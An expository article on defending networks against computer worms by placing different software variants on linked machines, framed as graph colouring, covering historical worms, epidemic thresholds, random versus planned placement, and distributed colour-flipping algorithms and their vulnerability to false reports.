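# Placing different software on neighbouring machines: graph colouring as a defence against worms

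## Worms, software variants and graph colouring

Software diversity is a defence against computer worms in which machines that do the same job run different programs. A worm breaks into a machine through a flaw in a particular program, so it normally cannot infect a machine that runs a different one. Few jobs have more than a handful of suitable programs, however, so many machines in any large network must run the same one. Since 2004, researchers have treated the choice of which machine runs which program as a problem in graph colouring, the part of mathematics that deals with labelling the points of a network so that linked points have different labels. If the labelling succeeds, a worm that enters one machine cannot infect its neighbours. The same problem arises when AI agents, which are programs built on language models, pass messages to one another and many of them run the same model.

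A *host* is any machine on the network, whether a desktop computer, a router or a radio sensor. A *variant* is one of several programs that do the same job and, ideally, share no exploitable flaw.

### How a worm finds its next host

A worm is a program that copies itself from host to host. Each copy must find another host, deliver an exploit and repeat the process from there. An exploit is input crafted so that a flaw in the receiving program lets the worm's code run. If every host runs the same program, every exploit that arrives can succeed. Infections then grow exponentially at first, because each new copy also searches for hosts, and level off when most attempts reach hosts that are already infected. The first famous worm, now known as the Morris worm, depended on particular software. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, recorded that this worm of 2 November 1988 could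 infect only Sun 3 machines and VAX computers running variants of 4 BSD UNIX, on an internet of more than 60,000 computers.

The most important difference between worms, for the placement of software variants, is how they find targets. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes scanning worms, which probe addresses in sequence or at random, from what it calls topological worms, which search the infected host for the addresses of other hosts. A plainer name for a topological worm is *link-following worm*.

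Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a scanning worm that exploited a buffer overflow (an input too long for its allotted memory, which overwrites the memory next to it) in Microsoft's SQL Server and in MSDE 2000, the desktop version of the same database engine. Microsoft had already released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak of 25 January 2003 from traffic that reached monitored networks. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected host sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In the first minute the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable hosts, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

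Slammer's spread did not depend on which hosts normally communicated with each other. A host escaped infection if it did not run the vulnerable database engine, or if its owner had patched it. Being one of only a few vulnerable hosts used to give some further protection, because random probes seldom hit a small population, but Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 hosts in under an hour.

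Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, spread by following links. According to the advisory from CERT (1999), the incident-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, it travelled as a macro, a small program embedded in a Microsoft Word document. When a user opened the document with macros enabled, the macro mailed it to the first 50 entries of every Outlook address book that the user could read. Melissa exploited no new flaw. It needed Word 97 or Word 2000, an installed copy of Outlook and a person to open the file. A Macintosh could store the infected document but could not mail it on. CERT calls Melissa a virus, and many authors reserve "worm" for programs that spread without human help, but Weaver and colleagues call it an e-mail worm. The choice of name does not affect which software variants to place on which machines.

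A link-following worm can also be fast. The time it needs to spread depends on the lengths of the shortest paths from the first infected host to the others, and these paths are short in most communication networks. Weaver and colleagues point out that it is also harder to notice than a scanning worm, because each infected host contacts only a few machines, most of which it would contact anyway.

The *contact network* of a worm is the graph whose points are hosts and whose edges are the links along which the infection can pass. The same machines can have different contact networks for different worms. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), compared four kinds. For a worm that probes internet addresses, the machines inside a corporation form an almost completely connected graph. For a worm that copies itself from disk to disk,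 two machines are linked if some user has administrator rights on both. Balthrop and colleagues measured this network for 382 machines at a large corporation. The other two networks link people, one through their address books and the other through the messages they have recently exchanged. Which graph a defender should colour therefore depends on how the worm spreads.

### Where variants come from

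The simplest variants are competing products that different companies have already written, such as two web browsers or two operating systems. But there are few of them, and their market shares are uneven. *On the Malware Front* (Kooij and van der Molen, 2012) lists shares for the third quarter of 2010: Internet Explorer had 46 per cent of browser use, Firefox 30, Chrome 12, and no other browser more than 6. Windows ran on 88 per cent of the machines that browsed the web.

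An organisation can also commission variants through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the method to Algirdas Avizienis in the 1970s, when its purpose was to keep a system running despite programming errors; the use of diverse software against deliberate attack came in the 1990s. Each additional version adds expense because it is another program to write, test and maintain.

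Machines can make variants with much less effort. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into an executable program, can arrange the same program differently each time, and an operating system can load it at different memory addresses on each start. An exploit that relies on finding a certain piece of code at a certain address then fails on most copies. These methods produce thousands of variants, enough for every host to have its own, and if they stopped every exploit there would be no need to plan which host gets which variant. But they don't change the program's logic, so an error in how a server checks passwords remains in every variant. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity* (2012), judged randomisation very effective in practice against attacks that corrupt memory, though attackers had found ways round some of it, and found no demonstration that it made software more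 secure in general.

To defend against the wider range of flaws, then, defenders depend on programs written by different people, and few are available. Even those few often go unused. Weaver and colleagues attribute software monocultures to ease of administration, the skills that people commonly learn, and monopoly. Zhang and colleagues add that diverse components are more expensive to maintain, may not work together, and bring little benefit if each is badly made. Separately written programs can also share a flaw, usually because they contain common code or follow a common specification, as Neti and colleagues observe.

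### Colouring a contact network

Suppose an office has six hosts, A to F. A, B and C all exchange mail with one another, so they form a triangle. C also exchanges mail with D, D with E, and E with F, which adds a chain to the triangle. The contact network has six links.

If all six hosts run one variant, a link-following worm that enters anywhere can reach them all. Suppose instead that there are two variants, red and blue, assigned by position, so that A, B and C run red and D, E and F run blue. A link between two hosts that run the same variant is a *same-variant edge* (also called "defective" or "monochromatic"). This assignment has five of them, and only the link between C and D joins different variants. A *same-variant island* is a set of hosts joined by same-variant edges. A worm with one exploit and one starting host can infect at most one island. This assignment has two islands of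 three hosts each.

If A, C and E run red instead, and B, D and F run blue, each variant's share is unchanged, but only the edge between A and C now joins two hosts running the same variant. A worm with an exploit for red that starts at A infects C and then stops. E also runs red, but the worm would have to pass through D, which runs blue, to reach it. The largest island has shrunk from three hosts to two without any additional software.

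No assignment of two variants can do better, because two of the three hosts in the triangle must run the same variant. Adding a third variant, green, allows a *proper colouring*, in which no edge joins two hosts with the same variant. Hosts A, D and F are red, B and E are blue, and C is green. Every island is then a single host.

Placement doesn't help against a scanning worm, which can attack any host directly. All six hosts are then neighbours of each other, so a proper colouring would need six variants. With two variants in equal shares, an exploit for the red variant infects three hosts wherever the variants are placed, which is still half as many as if all six ran the red variant.

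A greedy procedure gives an upper limit on the number of variants a proper colouring needs. It goes through the hosts in any order and gives each one the first variant that none of its neighbours has received so far. A host with *d* neighbours can have at most *d* variants already in use around it, so one more is always enough. The procedure therefore never needs more than one variant above the largest number of neighbours that any host has. In the office, C has three neighbours and the limit is four, but three variants suffice. The limit can be far higher than the number needed. For a mail server linked to 1,000 clients that have no links among themselves, the limit is 1,001, but two variants are enough, one for the server and one for all the clients.

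Finding the minimum number of variants is harder. To test quickly whether two are enough, one can start at any host, alternate the variants outwards, and check whether any two neighbours end up with the same one. With three variants, deciding whether a proper colouring exists is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly by going along the links, but nobody knows a method of finding one, or of showing that none exists, that runs in a manageable time on every large network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every assignment is impractical, since 100 hosts and three variants allow about 5 × 10^47 of them.

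NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many real networks are sparse or regular enough for a good program to colour them, and a defender seldom needs a perfect colouring. With a fixed set of variants, the practical aim is to leave few links between machines running the same variant, or to keep the connected groups of such machines small. Minimising the number of same-variant links is also hard in general, even with two variants, so the proposals use heuristics that give good assignments but not provably the best ones.

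### The epidemic threshold

Island size measures the damage when a worm spreads faster than anyone can clean up, as Slammer did. For slower infections, the question is whether the outbreak can persist while people repair their machines. The usual model is the susceptible-infected-susceptible model from mathematical biology, in which every host is either infected or healthy. An infected host passes the infection along each of its links at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ. It can then catch the infection again, because recovery means that someone has removed the worm without closing the security hole.

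The outbreak dies out if the ratio β/δ is below a certain value, the *epidemic threshold*, and persists if it is above. A rough calculation gives the threshold when every host has *d* neighbours. Early in an outbreak, an infected host infects others at a rate of about *d*β and stays infected for an average time of 1/δ, so it causes about *d*β/δ new infections. The outbreak grows if this number exceeds one, so the threshold is 1/*d*. Kooij and van der Molen derive the same value from the model's equations and extend it to populations in which some hosts are easier to infect than others.

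In real networks the number of neighbours varies, and the standard approximation replaces *d* with λ, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. This matrix has a row and a column for each host, with a 1 where two hosts have a link and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose every host starts with the number 1, and in each round its number becomes the sum of its neighbours' numbers from the previous round. Over many rounds, the average factor by which the total grows per round approaches λ. If every host has *d* neighbours, each round multiplies every number by *d*, so λ = *d* and the threshold 1/λ is again 1/*d*.

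Hosts with very many links raise λ. In a network of one hub and 100 hosts linked only to it, the average host has about two neighbours, but λ is 10 and the estimated threshold is 0.1. Some e-mail networks have such hubs. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002) describes one and concludes that the threshold for e-mail worms may be very low or may vanish. The two e-mail networks that Balthrop and colleagues measured had fewer extreme hubs, so a vanishing threshold is not a general property of e-mail.

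A worm with one exploit can spread only over links between machines running the same software variant, so the relevant λ is that of the contact network with all other links removed. The values for the six-host office are as follows.

| Assignment | Same-variant edges | Largest island | λ | Threshold 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant everywhere | 6 | 6 hosts | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| Red on A, B, C; blue on D, E, F | 5 | 3 hosts | 2 | 0.5 |
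| Red on A, C, E; blue on B, D, F | 1 | 2 hosts | 1 | 1 |
| Proper colouring with three variants | 0 | 1 host | 0 | none: no spread |

Six hosts are too few for the approximation to be accurate, and on sparse networks in general the true threshold is somewhat above 1/λ. But the approximation gets the direction of the effect right. The clumsy two-variant assignment hardly raises the monoculture's threshold, while the careful one doubles it.

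Kooij and van der Molen calculate the effect of software diversity without planned placement. In their model, every host has the same mixture of variants among its neighbours. If a fraction *n* of the hosts runs the vulnerable program, the infection persists only where *d*β/δ is greater than 1/*n*. With 2010 market shares, this threshold is 1.13 for Windows and 3.34 for Firefox, though they warn that market-share statistics vary too much for firm conclusions. Planned placement aims to give each host fewer neighbours running its own variant than it would have in this even mixture.

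### What the method assumes

All of this reasoning depends on the assumptions that an exploit works on only one variant and that the worm travels only along links the planner knows. Attackers have reason to violate both. Nimda, a 2001 worm, attacked web servers at random addresses and also copied itself between shared disks, so no single contact network described its spread. Balthrop and colleagues warn that worm writers can change the network over which a worm spreads to get round a particular defence, and they doubt that any control that depends on a detailed picture of the network will work in general. They were writing about vaccinating highly connected hosts, but a colouring depends on the same picture.

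In the office of six, either failure alone removes the protection of the proper colouring. A scanning worm infects all three red hosts, A, D and F, even though no two of them are linked. A link-following worm whose exploit works on both red and blue makes D, E and F a single island, as large as the largest one under the clumsy two-variant assignment.

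## What random placement achieves and what planning adds

In *random placement*, each host gets a variant chosen at random, independently of its neighbours. In *planned placement*, a central planner or the hosts themselves choose variants based on the contact network. Random placement requires no map of the links and no revision when they change, so planning is worth the extra effort only where it leaves much smaller islands. The calculations below assume a worm that has one exploit, starts at a randomly chosen host running the vulnerable variant, and spreads faster than anyone can clean up. Such a worm infects the whole same-variant island where it starts.

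### A ring of six hosts

Suppose six hosts form a ring, so that each has two neighbours. The worm infects all six if they run the same variant, but only one if red and blue alternate around the ring, because then there are no same-variant edges.

If a fair coin decides each host's variant and the first infected host is red, the other five hosts have 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns of red and blue. The table groups these patterns by the size of the first host's island.

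| Size of the island | Patterns | Size × patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 89 |

In the row for three hosts, for example, the island must include the first host, so it can lie in three positions. The hosts just beyond its two ends must be blue, and the one remaining host can be either colour, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 patterns.

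The average island has 89/32 = 2.78 hosts. Five of the six infections are avoidable, and coin tosses avoid 3.22 of them on average, or nearly two thirds. The results vary widely, though, and in 10 of the 32 patterns the worm infects at least four hosts. Counting both colours for the first host, only two of the 64 possible assignments alternate all the way round.

Part of the loss comes from uneven draws, such as five reds and one blue. If the defender fixes the numbers at three red and three blue and only shuffles their positions, the average outbreak falls to exactly two hosts. Careless planning can do worse than coin flips. If three adjacent hosts run red and the other three run blue, as might happen when two departments each pick their own software, every outbreak infects three hosts.

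A longer ring hardly changes the result for random placement. The worm spreads at least one host in a given direction with probability 1/2, at least two with probability 1/4, and so on, so the average island approaches 1 + 2(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 hosts. On a ring of 1,000 hosts, a worm infects all 1,000 in a monoculture, about three under random placement and one under planned placement. Random placement achieves almost all of the reduction because one host with different software on each side is enough to stop the worm.

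### Random networks

In most networks, a worm can leave a host by more than two links. The standard model for studying such networks is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of *n* hosts is linked with the same small probability. Suppose the average host has *c* links and there are *k* equally common software variants.

Under random placement, the two ends of a link match with probability 1/*k*, so about 1/*k* of the links are same-variant edges. The hosts of any one variant form a smaller random graph, in which the average host has *c*/*k* links. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1960 that such graphs change abruptly when the average number of links per host passes one. *Chasing the k-colorability threshold* (Coja-Oghlan and Vilenchik, 2013) traces the whole later theory of random graphs to this result. Below an average of one link per host, all connected groups are tiny compared with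 the network, but above it, one group contains a fixed share of all the hosts, however large the network is. Random placement therefore prevents large islands only while *c* is below *k*.

Suppose a network has 10,000 hosts, with four links each on average, and three variants placed at random. The average host then has 4/3 links to hosts running the same variant, which is above one. The share *S* of a variant's hosts that lie in its largest island satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*/*k*), because a host is outside that island only if none of its links leads into it. The solution is about 0.45. Each variant has an island of about 1,500 hosts, and a worm that starts at random has a 45 per cent chance of starting in one. With two links per host, the worm would start in an island of three hosts on average.

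A planner can do better if the network has a proper colouring. A simple count gives an upper limit on how many links such a network can have. There are *k*^*n* assignments and about *cn*/2 links, and the ends of each link differ with probability 1 − 1/*k*, so the expected number of proper colourings is about *k*^*n* × (1 − 1/*k*)^(*cn*/2). As *n* grows, this number shrinks towards zero if *c* exceeds 5.4 with three variants, or 9.6 with four. The true limits are lower, because rare networks with very many proper colourings inflate the average.

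Zdeborová and Krząkała (2007), in *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs*, give the limits as 4.69 for three variants and 8.90 for four. Almost every large random network has a proper colouring below the limit, and almost none does above it. These values come from the cavity method, a statistical physics technique whose results agree with every proven bound but are not themselves proofs. When the number of variants, *k*, is large, proven bounds nearly determine the limit. Coja-Oghlan and Vilenchik proved that it is at least 2*k* ln *k* − ln *k* − 1.39, and the best upper bound they report is 2*k* ln *k* − ln *k* − 1. The often-quoted leading term, 2*k* ln *k*, overestimates the limit for small *k*, giving 6.6 for three variants and 11.1 for four.

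| Variants | Average links at which random placement starts to leave large islands | Average links up to which a proper colouring typically exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 42.93 |

In a random network with eight links per host, random placement needs more than eight variants to prevent large islands, while planned placement can keep linked hosts from sharing a variant with just four. The table starts at three variants because two are rarely enough for a proper colouring. A single loop with an odd number of hosts makes a two-variant colouring impossible, and random networks with more than one link per host nearly always contain such a loop.

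For slower worms, random placement roughly multiplies the epidemic threshold by *k*, as in the even mixture that Kooij and van der Molen modelled. In the simulations in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2005), random placement raised the threshold and planned placement raised it further.

### Finding a colouring that exists

The limits in the table show when a proper colouring exists, but not how to find one. One simple method repeatedly picks a host with the fewest variants still available to it and assigns one of those at random. According to *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008), this succeeds on random networks with up to about *k* ln *k* links per host, half the density at which proper colourings disappear. In other words, a random network is easy to colour with twice as many variants as necessary.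 Nobody then knew a fast algorithm that did better by any fixed proportion when *k* is large, and Coja-Oghlan and Vilenchik reported the same gap five years later.

Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan looked for the cause in the set of all proper colourings. In networks below half the limiting density, a planner can typically change any host's variant and repair the colouring by changing a vanishing share of the others. Above that density, the colourings form an enormous number of separate clusters. A planner who moves from one cluster to another by changing one host at a time has to pass through assignments with very many same-variant edges. Nearly every host is also rigid, meaning that a planner who changes its variant has to change a fixed share of all the other hosts to restore a proper colouring. An algorithm that improves an assignment step by step can therefore easily get stuck, and so could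 an administrator who has to replace the software on one machine.

It is less clear how much this matters to a defender with three or four variants, because the theorems describe large *k* and, by the paper's rough estimate, begin to apply at about 20 variants. Zdeborová and Krząkała also dispute part of the explanation. They argue that colourings more likely become hard to find when hosts become rigid, and that clustering alone is not enough. For three variants, they cite an algorithm proven to succeed up to 4.03 links per host, close to the limit of 4.69. The network of 10,000 hosts with four links each is within that range, so a planner can replace its islands of 1,500 hosts with islands of one.

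A defender can also accept a few links between hosts running the same variant, and a simple procedure can then deliver much of what planning offers. Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*, tested a procedure that starts from random placement and repeatedly picks a host, which switches to the variant that the fewest of its neighbours run. On a random network of 1,000 hosts with 15 links each on average, it reached an essentially proper colouring with ten variants, though in theory six should be enough at that density. With ten variants, random placement would leave about 58 of each variant's 100 hosts in a single island. Avoiding large islands through random placement would take more than 15 variants.

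### Hubs

In an Erdős–Rényi network, most hosts have a similar number of links. Networks with hubs benefit more from planning. If *k* variants are placed at random, a hub with *d* links has about *d*/*k* neighbours that run the same variant as it does. With 1,000 links and five variants, an infected hub can pass the worm to about 200 hosts in one step.

The simplest case is a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other links. With two variants placed at random, about 50 of the neighbours match the hub, and a worm that starts at a randomly chosen host infects 26 or 27 hosts on average. With five variants, about 20 neighbours still match. With planning, two variants are enough to limit every outbreak to one host, because the hub can run one variant and all its neighbours the other, as with the mail server and its clients.

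Even a small minority of hubs makes random placement less effective. In a randomly connected network of 10,000 hosts, where 9,900 have four links each and 100 are hubs with 100 links each, the average host has fewer than five links. But a fifth of all link ends belong to hubs, so a worm that follows a link often arrives at one. The host at the far end of a link has about 22 further links on average, so random placement needs more than 22 variants to prevent large islands.

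Suppose the defender instead reserves one variant for the hubs and distributes three others at random among the ordinary hosts. A worm that infects a hub can then spread only among the 100 hubs. A worm that reaches an ordinary host along a link has about 2.4 further links to ordinary hosts, and a third of those lead to hosts running the same variant. Each infection therefore causes about 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. This defence uses four variants, and the defender needs to know only which hosts are hubs.

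Some algorithms take account of how well connected each host is. One by Huang and colleagues, included in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, assigns variants to the most central hosts first, while there is still freedom of choice. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues weighted each conflict according to the neighbour's number of links, so that a host that must match some neighbour tends to match one with few links. The weighting made no significant difference on the Erdős–Rényi network. On a network of 1,000 hosts with pronounced hubs and about 12 links per host, it made little difference with three variants but a clear one with nine. It even reduced the unweighted number of same-variant links, although the unweighted rule minimises that number at every step. The paper does not establish why.

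### When there are too few variants

If no proper colouring exists, a planner can still limit how many same-variant neighbours each host has. Suppose there are *k* variants and no host has more than Δ links. A 1966 result by László Lovász, cited in *List Defective Colorings* (Fuchs and Kuhn, 2023), shows that there is always an assignment in which no host has more than *d* same-variant neighbours if *k*(*d* + 1) is greater than Δ.

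The proof starts with any assignment and, whenever a host has more than *d* matching neighbours, switches it to the variant least common among its neighbours. That variant occurs at most Δ/*k* times, which is less than *d* + 1, so the host now has at most *d* matches. Every switch lowers the number of same-variant edges, so the process must end. With three variants and at most five links per host, *d* can be 1, which makes every island a single host or a pair.

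For larger values of *d* the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because hosts with two matching neighbours each can form a chain of any length. *Defective and Clustered Graph Colouring* (2018), a survey of the mathematics, therefore treats the number of matching neighbours and the size of the islands as separate problems. Linial, Sheffet and colleagues, in *Graph coloring with no large monochromatic components*, collect what mathematicians know about island size with two variants:

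| Most links per host | Largest island under the best placement of two variants |
|---|---|
| 3 | at most 2 hosts |
| 4 | at most 6 hosts |
| 5 | at most 20,000 hosts, in a network of any size |
| 6 | no fixed limit: some networks force arbitrarily large islands |
| 7 | in some networks, a fixed share of all hosts |

The figure of 20,000 comes from the proof, and the true value may be much smaller. The row for four links shows how much planning can help. Suppose 10,000 hosts have exactly four links each, connected at random, and two variants are placed on them at random. After following a link to a matching host, the worm has three further links to try, and on average one and a half of them lead to matching hosts, so large islands remain. By a calculation like the earlier one, the largest island of each variant has about 4,300 of its 5,000 hosts. With the best placement, no island has more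 than six hosts.

Planning's advantage over random placement disappears as links become more numerous. Broutin and Kang (2014), in *Bounded monochromatic components for random graphs*, studied random networks in which the average number of links per host grows with the size of the network. If the number of variants is far below what a proper colouring requires, every possible assignment gives at least one variant an island of connected hosts about as large as the average variant's share of hosts. A random network with an average of 1,000 links per host needs about 108 variants for a proper colouring. If the defender has only five, the result suggests that even the best plan will leave an island containing about a fifth of all the hosts, which is about what random placement achieves.

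### Scanning worms

A scanning worm is the extreme case, because its contact network is the complete graph, in which every host has a link to every other. If *m* hosts run a given variant, they form one island, and a worm that exploits that variant infects all *m*. Rearranging the variants without changing how many hosts run each one leaves every island the same size, so placement has no effect.

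Only the share of hosts running each variant matters. Dividing *n* hosts equally among *k* variants limits the loss to *n*/*k* hosts. On the six-host ring, an equal split between two variants loses three hosts. Assigning the variants by coin toss loses 3.5 on average, because each of the five other hosts matches the first with probability 1/2. The average difference between random placement and an equal split is always less than one host. Unequal shares increase the loss far more. Three variants with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent leave 80 per cent of the hosts open to one exploit, compared with 50 per cent for two variants with equal shares.

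Placement also does not affect how fast a scanning worm spreads. The chance that a random probe finds a vulnerable host equals the share of addresses that run the vulnerable software. If half of Slammer's victims had run a different database engine, its early doubling time would have been about 17 seconds instead of 8.5, wherever those machines were in the network.

A plan that considers only link-following worms can increase the damage from scanning worms. The perfect colouring of the hub and its 100 neighbours puts 100 of the 101 hosts on one variant, whereas random placement of the same two variants would expose only about half the hosts to a scanning worm. With a third variant, the planner can limit both kinds of worm by giving the hub its own variant and dividing its neighbours equally between the other two.

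### Which networks gain most

Planning improves most on random placement where hosts have many links in a simple pattern. Suppose 1,000 client machines are each linked to all of 50 servers, with no other links. Randomly placing two variants leaves two islands of about 525 hosts each. If the servers run one variant and the clients the other, no two linked hosts run the same variant. This example assumes that clients and servers could run the same vulnerable software, such as one operating system. Where they already run different programs, the network has this protection without planning.

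By the four-colour theorem, four variants are enough for a proper colouring of any network, however large, that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. Linial and colleagues prove that with only two variants, a planner can keep the largest island in such a network of *n* hosts to the order of *n*^(2/3) hosts, so the island's share of the network shrinks as the network grows.

In networks without such a pattern, planning helps most when hosts have too many links on average for random placement to work, but few enough to allow a colouring with few conflicts. With three or four variants, that range is roughly three to nine links per host. Hubs widen the range because they make random placement fail even in networks where the average host has few links.

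Planning adds little on long chains and rings, because random placement already breaks them into small pieces. It also adds little on dense networks without a pattern, because no plan can break them up. Close-knit groups within a network make planning harder too. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues divided 1,000 hosts into two equal groups and kept the average at about ten links per host. As they moved links from between the groups to within them, both the number of same-variant links and the size of the largest island increased. This is probably because giving the two groups different variants removes every conflict on the links between them but none on the links within them.

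All these comparisons assume a fixed contact network. Zhang and colleagues note that most research on colouring for software diversity does the same, and that colouring's efficiency and effectiveness on changing networks remain unproven. A new link between two hosts with the same variant can join two islands, and a planner who does not know about the link cannot respond. Random placement is no worse after such a change than before, if the number of links stays about the same.

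## Hosts that choose their own variant: distributed colouring of e-mail and router networks

A central planner needs a current map of every link, and in a large e-mail network nobody keeps one. But each user's machine stores the addresses of that user's contacts. A host that can query its contacts for the variants they run can choose a different one without a map. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, designed several algorithms that work this way. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for techniques that make one system differ from another. O'Donnell and Sethu assumed a few interchangeable packages were available and studied how to get the most protection from them across a network. They wanted to stop an attacker who controls one host from using a single exploit to take over its neighbours, and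 then the neighbours' neighbours.

They tested the algorithms in simulation on a network drawn from e-mail logs at their university, Drexel. O'Donnell's doctoral dissertation, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, used nine months of e-mail traffic. Such logs only approximate the links a worm would follow. Melissa, for example, mailed itself to address-book entries, which can include people the victim has not written to for years.

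### Random choice, flipping and swapping

*A Biodiversity Approach to Cyber Security* (Jackson, 2017) describes four algorithms from the 2004 work. The simplest is random placement, in which each host picks a variant at random and keeps it. In *colour flipping*, each host checks its neighbours at random intervals and changes its variant if many of them run the same one. In *colour swapping*, two hosts exchange variants. A hybrid of flipping and swapping produced the best distribution of variants across the network.

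Flipping can change how many hosts run each variant, while swapping keeps those numbers fixed. In the earlier example of a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other links, colour flipping with two variants ends with the hub as the only host running its variant. This stops a link-following worm but leaves the other 100 hosts open to a scanning worm. If the hosts swap instead, and 51 run red and 50 run blue, the hub will always match at least 49 of its neighbours. Swapping therefore suits an organisation that has bought a fixed number of licences for each package, or one that worries mainly about scanning worms.

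### What colour flipping guarantees

The rule is easiest to analyse in a strict form, where hosts act one at a time and each switches only if another variant is less common among its neighbours than its own. The hosts then carry out the procedure in Lovász's proof themselves. Each switch reduces the number of same-variant edges by at least one, so the switching must stop.

When the flipping stops, a host with *d* neighbours matches at most *d*/*k* of them, where *k* is the number of variants. If it matches *m* neighbours, every other variant must also occur at least *m* times among its neighbours, or the host would switch, so *km* is at most *d*. The limit rounds down to a whole number, which helps hosts with few links most. With four variants, a host with up to three neighbours matches none of them, and a host with four to seven matches at most one. If there are more variants than any host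 has neighbours, the result is a proper colouring.

The hosts also need few flips. A network of 1,000 hosts with ten links each has 5,000 links. After random placement of four variants, about 1,250 of these links join hosts with the same variant, so the hosts make at most about 1,250 flips, an average of 1.25 per host.

The same reasoning covers a network that changes. A new link adds at most one same-variant edge and a lost link adds none, so the total number of flips never exceeds the number of same-variant edges at the start plus the number of links added since. Losing a link can still cause a flip, because when a host loses a neighbour with a different variant, that variant may become less common among its remaining neighbours than its own. Jackson objects that colouring algorithms tend to require knowledge of every link, and that compulsory assignment of software would be difficult where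 hosts move and links constantly change. Colour flipping needs no complete map, but a person or an automatic installer must still replace a program at each flip. This is manageable if a user gains a few new correspondents a week, but much less so if a moving radio meets hundreds of others in an hour.

The guarantee is weak for the network as a whole. If every host matched exactly 1/*k* of its neighbours, 1/*k* of all links would be same-variant edges, which is what random placement gives on average. Colour flipping usually does much better in simulations, but the proof does not guarantee this. The proof also does not limit the size of islands once hosts may match two or more neighbours, which is why colour flipping fails in dense radio networks.

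### Where flipping gets stuck

Suppose four hosts in a ring run red, red, blue and blue, in that order. Two of the four links join hosts with the same variant. Each host matches one neighbour and differs from the other, so switching would remove one match and create another. Under the strict rule no host switches, although alternating red and blue would remove every match.

Swapping the variants of the second and third hosts solves this case, because the ring then runs red, blue, red, blue. Swapping fails when all four hosts run red, but two flips, by hosts on opposite sides of the ring, give a proper colouring. This is one reason to expect better assignments from a hybrid that uses both moves. A hybrid can still get stuck, for example on a ring of eight hosts that run red, red, blue, red, blue, blue, red, blue. Two links there join hosts with the same variant. The nearest proper colouring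 differs in four places, so no single flip or swap can reach it, and none reduces the number of such links.

Hosts can also escape such traps by switching variants even when the switch doesn't reduce their matches. In the version that Garcia-Lebron and colleagues tested, a host with no matching neighbour keeps its variant. Any other host chooses at random among the variants that would give it the fewest matches, which may include its current one. On the ring of four, a host therefore switches on half of its turns. After one such switch, one host has two matching neighbours, and if it goes next, it completes the proper colouring. If each turn goes to a randomly chosen host, the ring takes eight turns on average to reach a proper colouring.

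The drawback is extra installation work, which may never end. A ring of five hosts has no proper colouring with two variants, so at least one link always joins matching hosts. When there is only one such link, either of its hosts can switch variants, but this just moves the match to the next link round the ring. The hosts can go on replacing software indefinitely without reducing the number of matches.

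All of this assumes that neighbours do not switch at the same moment. Suppose every host runs red, blue is the only alternative, and all of them check their neighbours at once. Each finds no blue neighbour and switches to blue. In the next round they all switch back, so the network remains a monoculture. Random intervals between checks make this unlikely, but installing a program takes time, and a neighbour that checks during the installation acts on old information. A host could prevent this by announcing its switch in advance, so that its neighbours wait. Alternatively, hosts on the same schedule could each switch with probability one half. Two linked hosts with the same variant would then take two rounds on average to end up with different variants.

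### False reports

When a host chooses its variant according to its neighbours' reports, a malicious neighbour can influence the choice. O'Donnell and Sethu therefore also studied how well each algorithm withstands an attack on the algorithm itself. In the simulated attack that Jackson describes, one variant is vulnerable and the attacker tries to make every host switch to it. Malicious hosts lie about their own variant or about a swap they propose. If they succeed, the attacker needs an exploit for only the vulnerable variant.

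Suppose an attacker controls the hub with 100 neighbours, and the hub runs red while all its neighbours run blue. If the hub falsely reports that it runs blue, each neighbour sees that its only contact matches it and switches to red. The attacker can then infect all 100. Under random placement of two variants, where hosts ignore reports, the attacker would have infected about 50.

Hosts with more contacts are harder to deceive. In a properly coloured network with two variants, a blue host has only red neighbours. Under the strict rule, it switches to red only if more neighbours falsely report blue than truthfully report red, so the attacker needs to control most of the host's neighbours. With more variants, the false reports have to make every other colour look more common than red.

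The protection depends on how the rule handles ties. Suppose red and blue alternate around a ring of any even length, and the attacker controls one red host, which falsely reports that it is blue. Its blue neighbour receives one report of blue and one of red. Under the strict rule the neighbour stays blue, because switching seems to bring no gain. If hosts choose at random between equally good variants, the neighbour sooner or later switches to red. The worm infects it, and then the red host on its other side, which makes the same false report to the next blue host. A single malicious host can eventually take the whole ring. The random choice that frees a ring of four from a poor assignment therefore also exposes a perfect assignment to attack. In his dissertation, O'Donnell studied this kind of trade-off between the quality of the assignment an algorithm produces and the algorithm's tolerance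 of attack.

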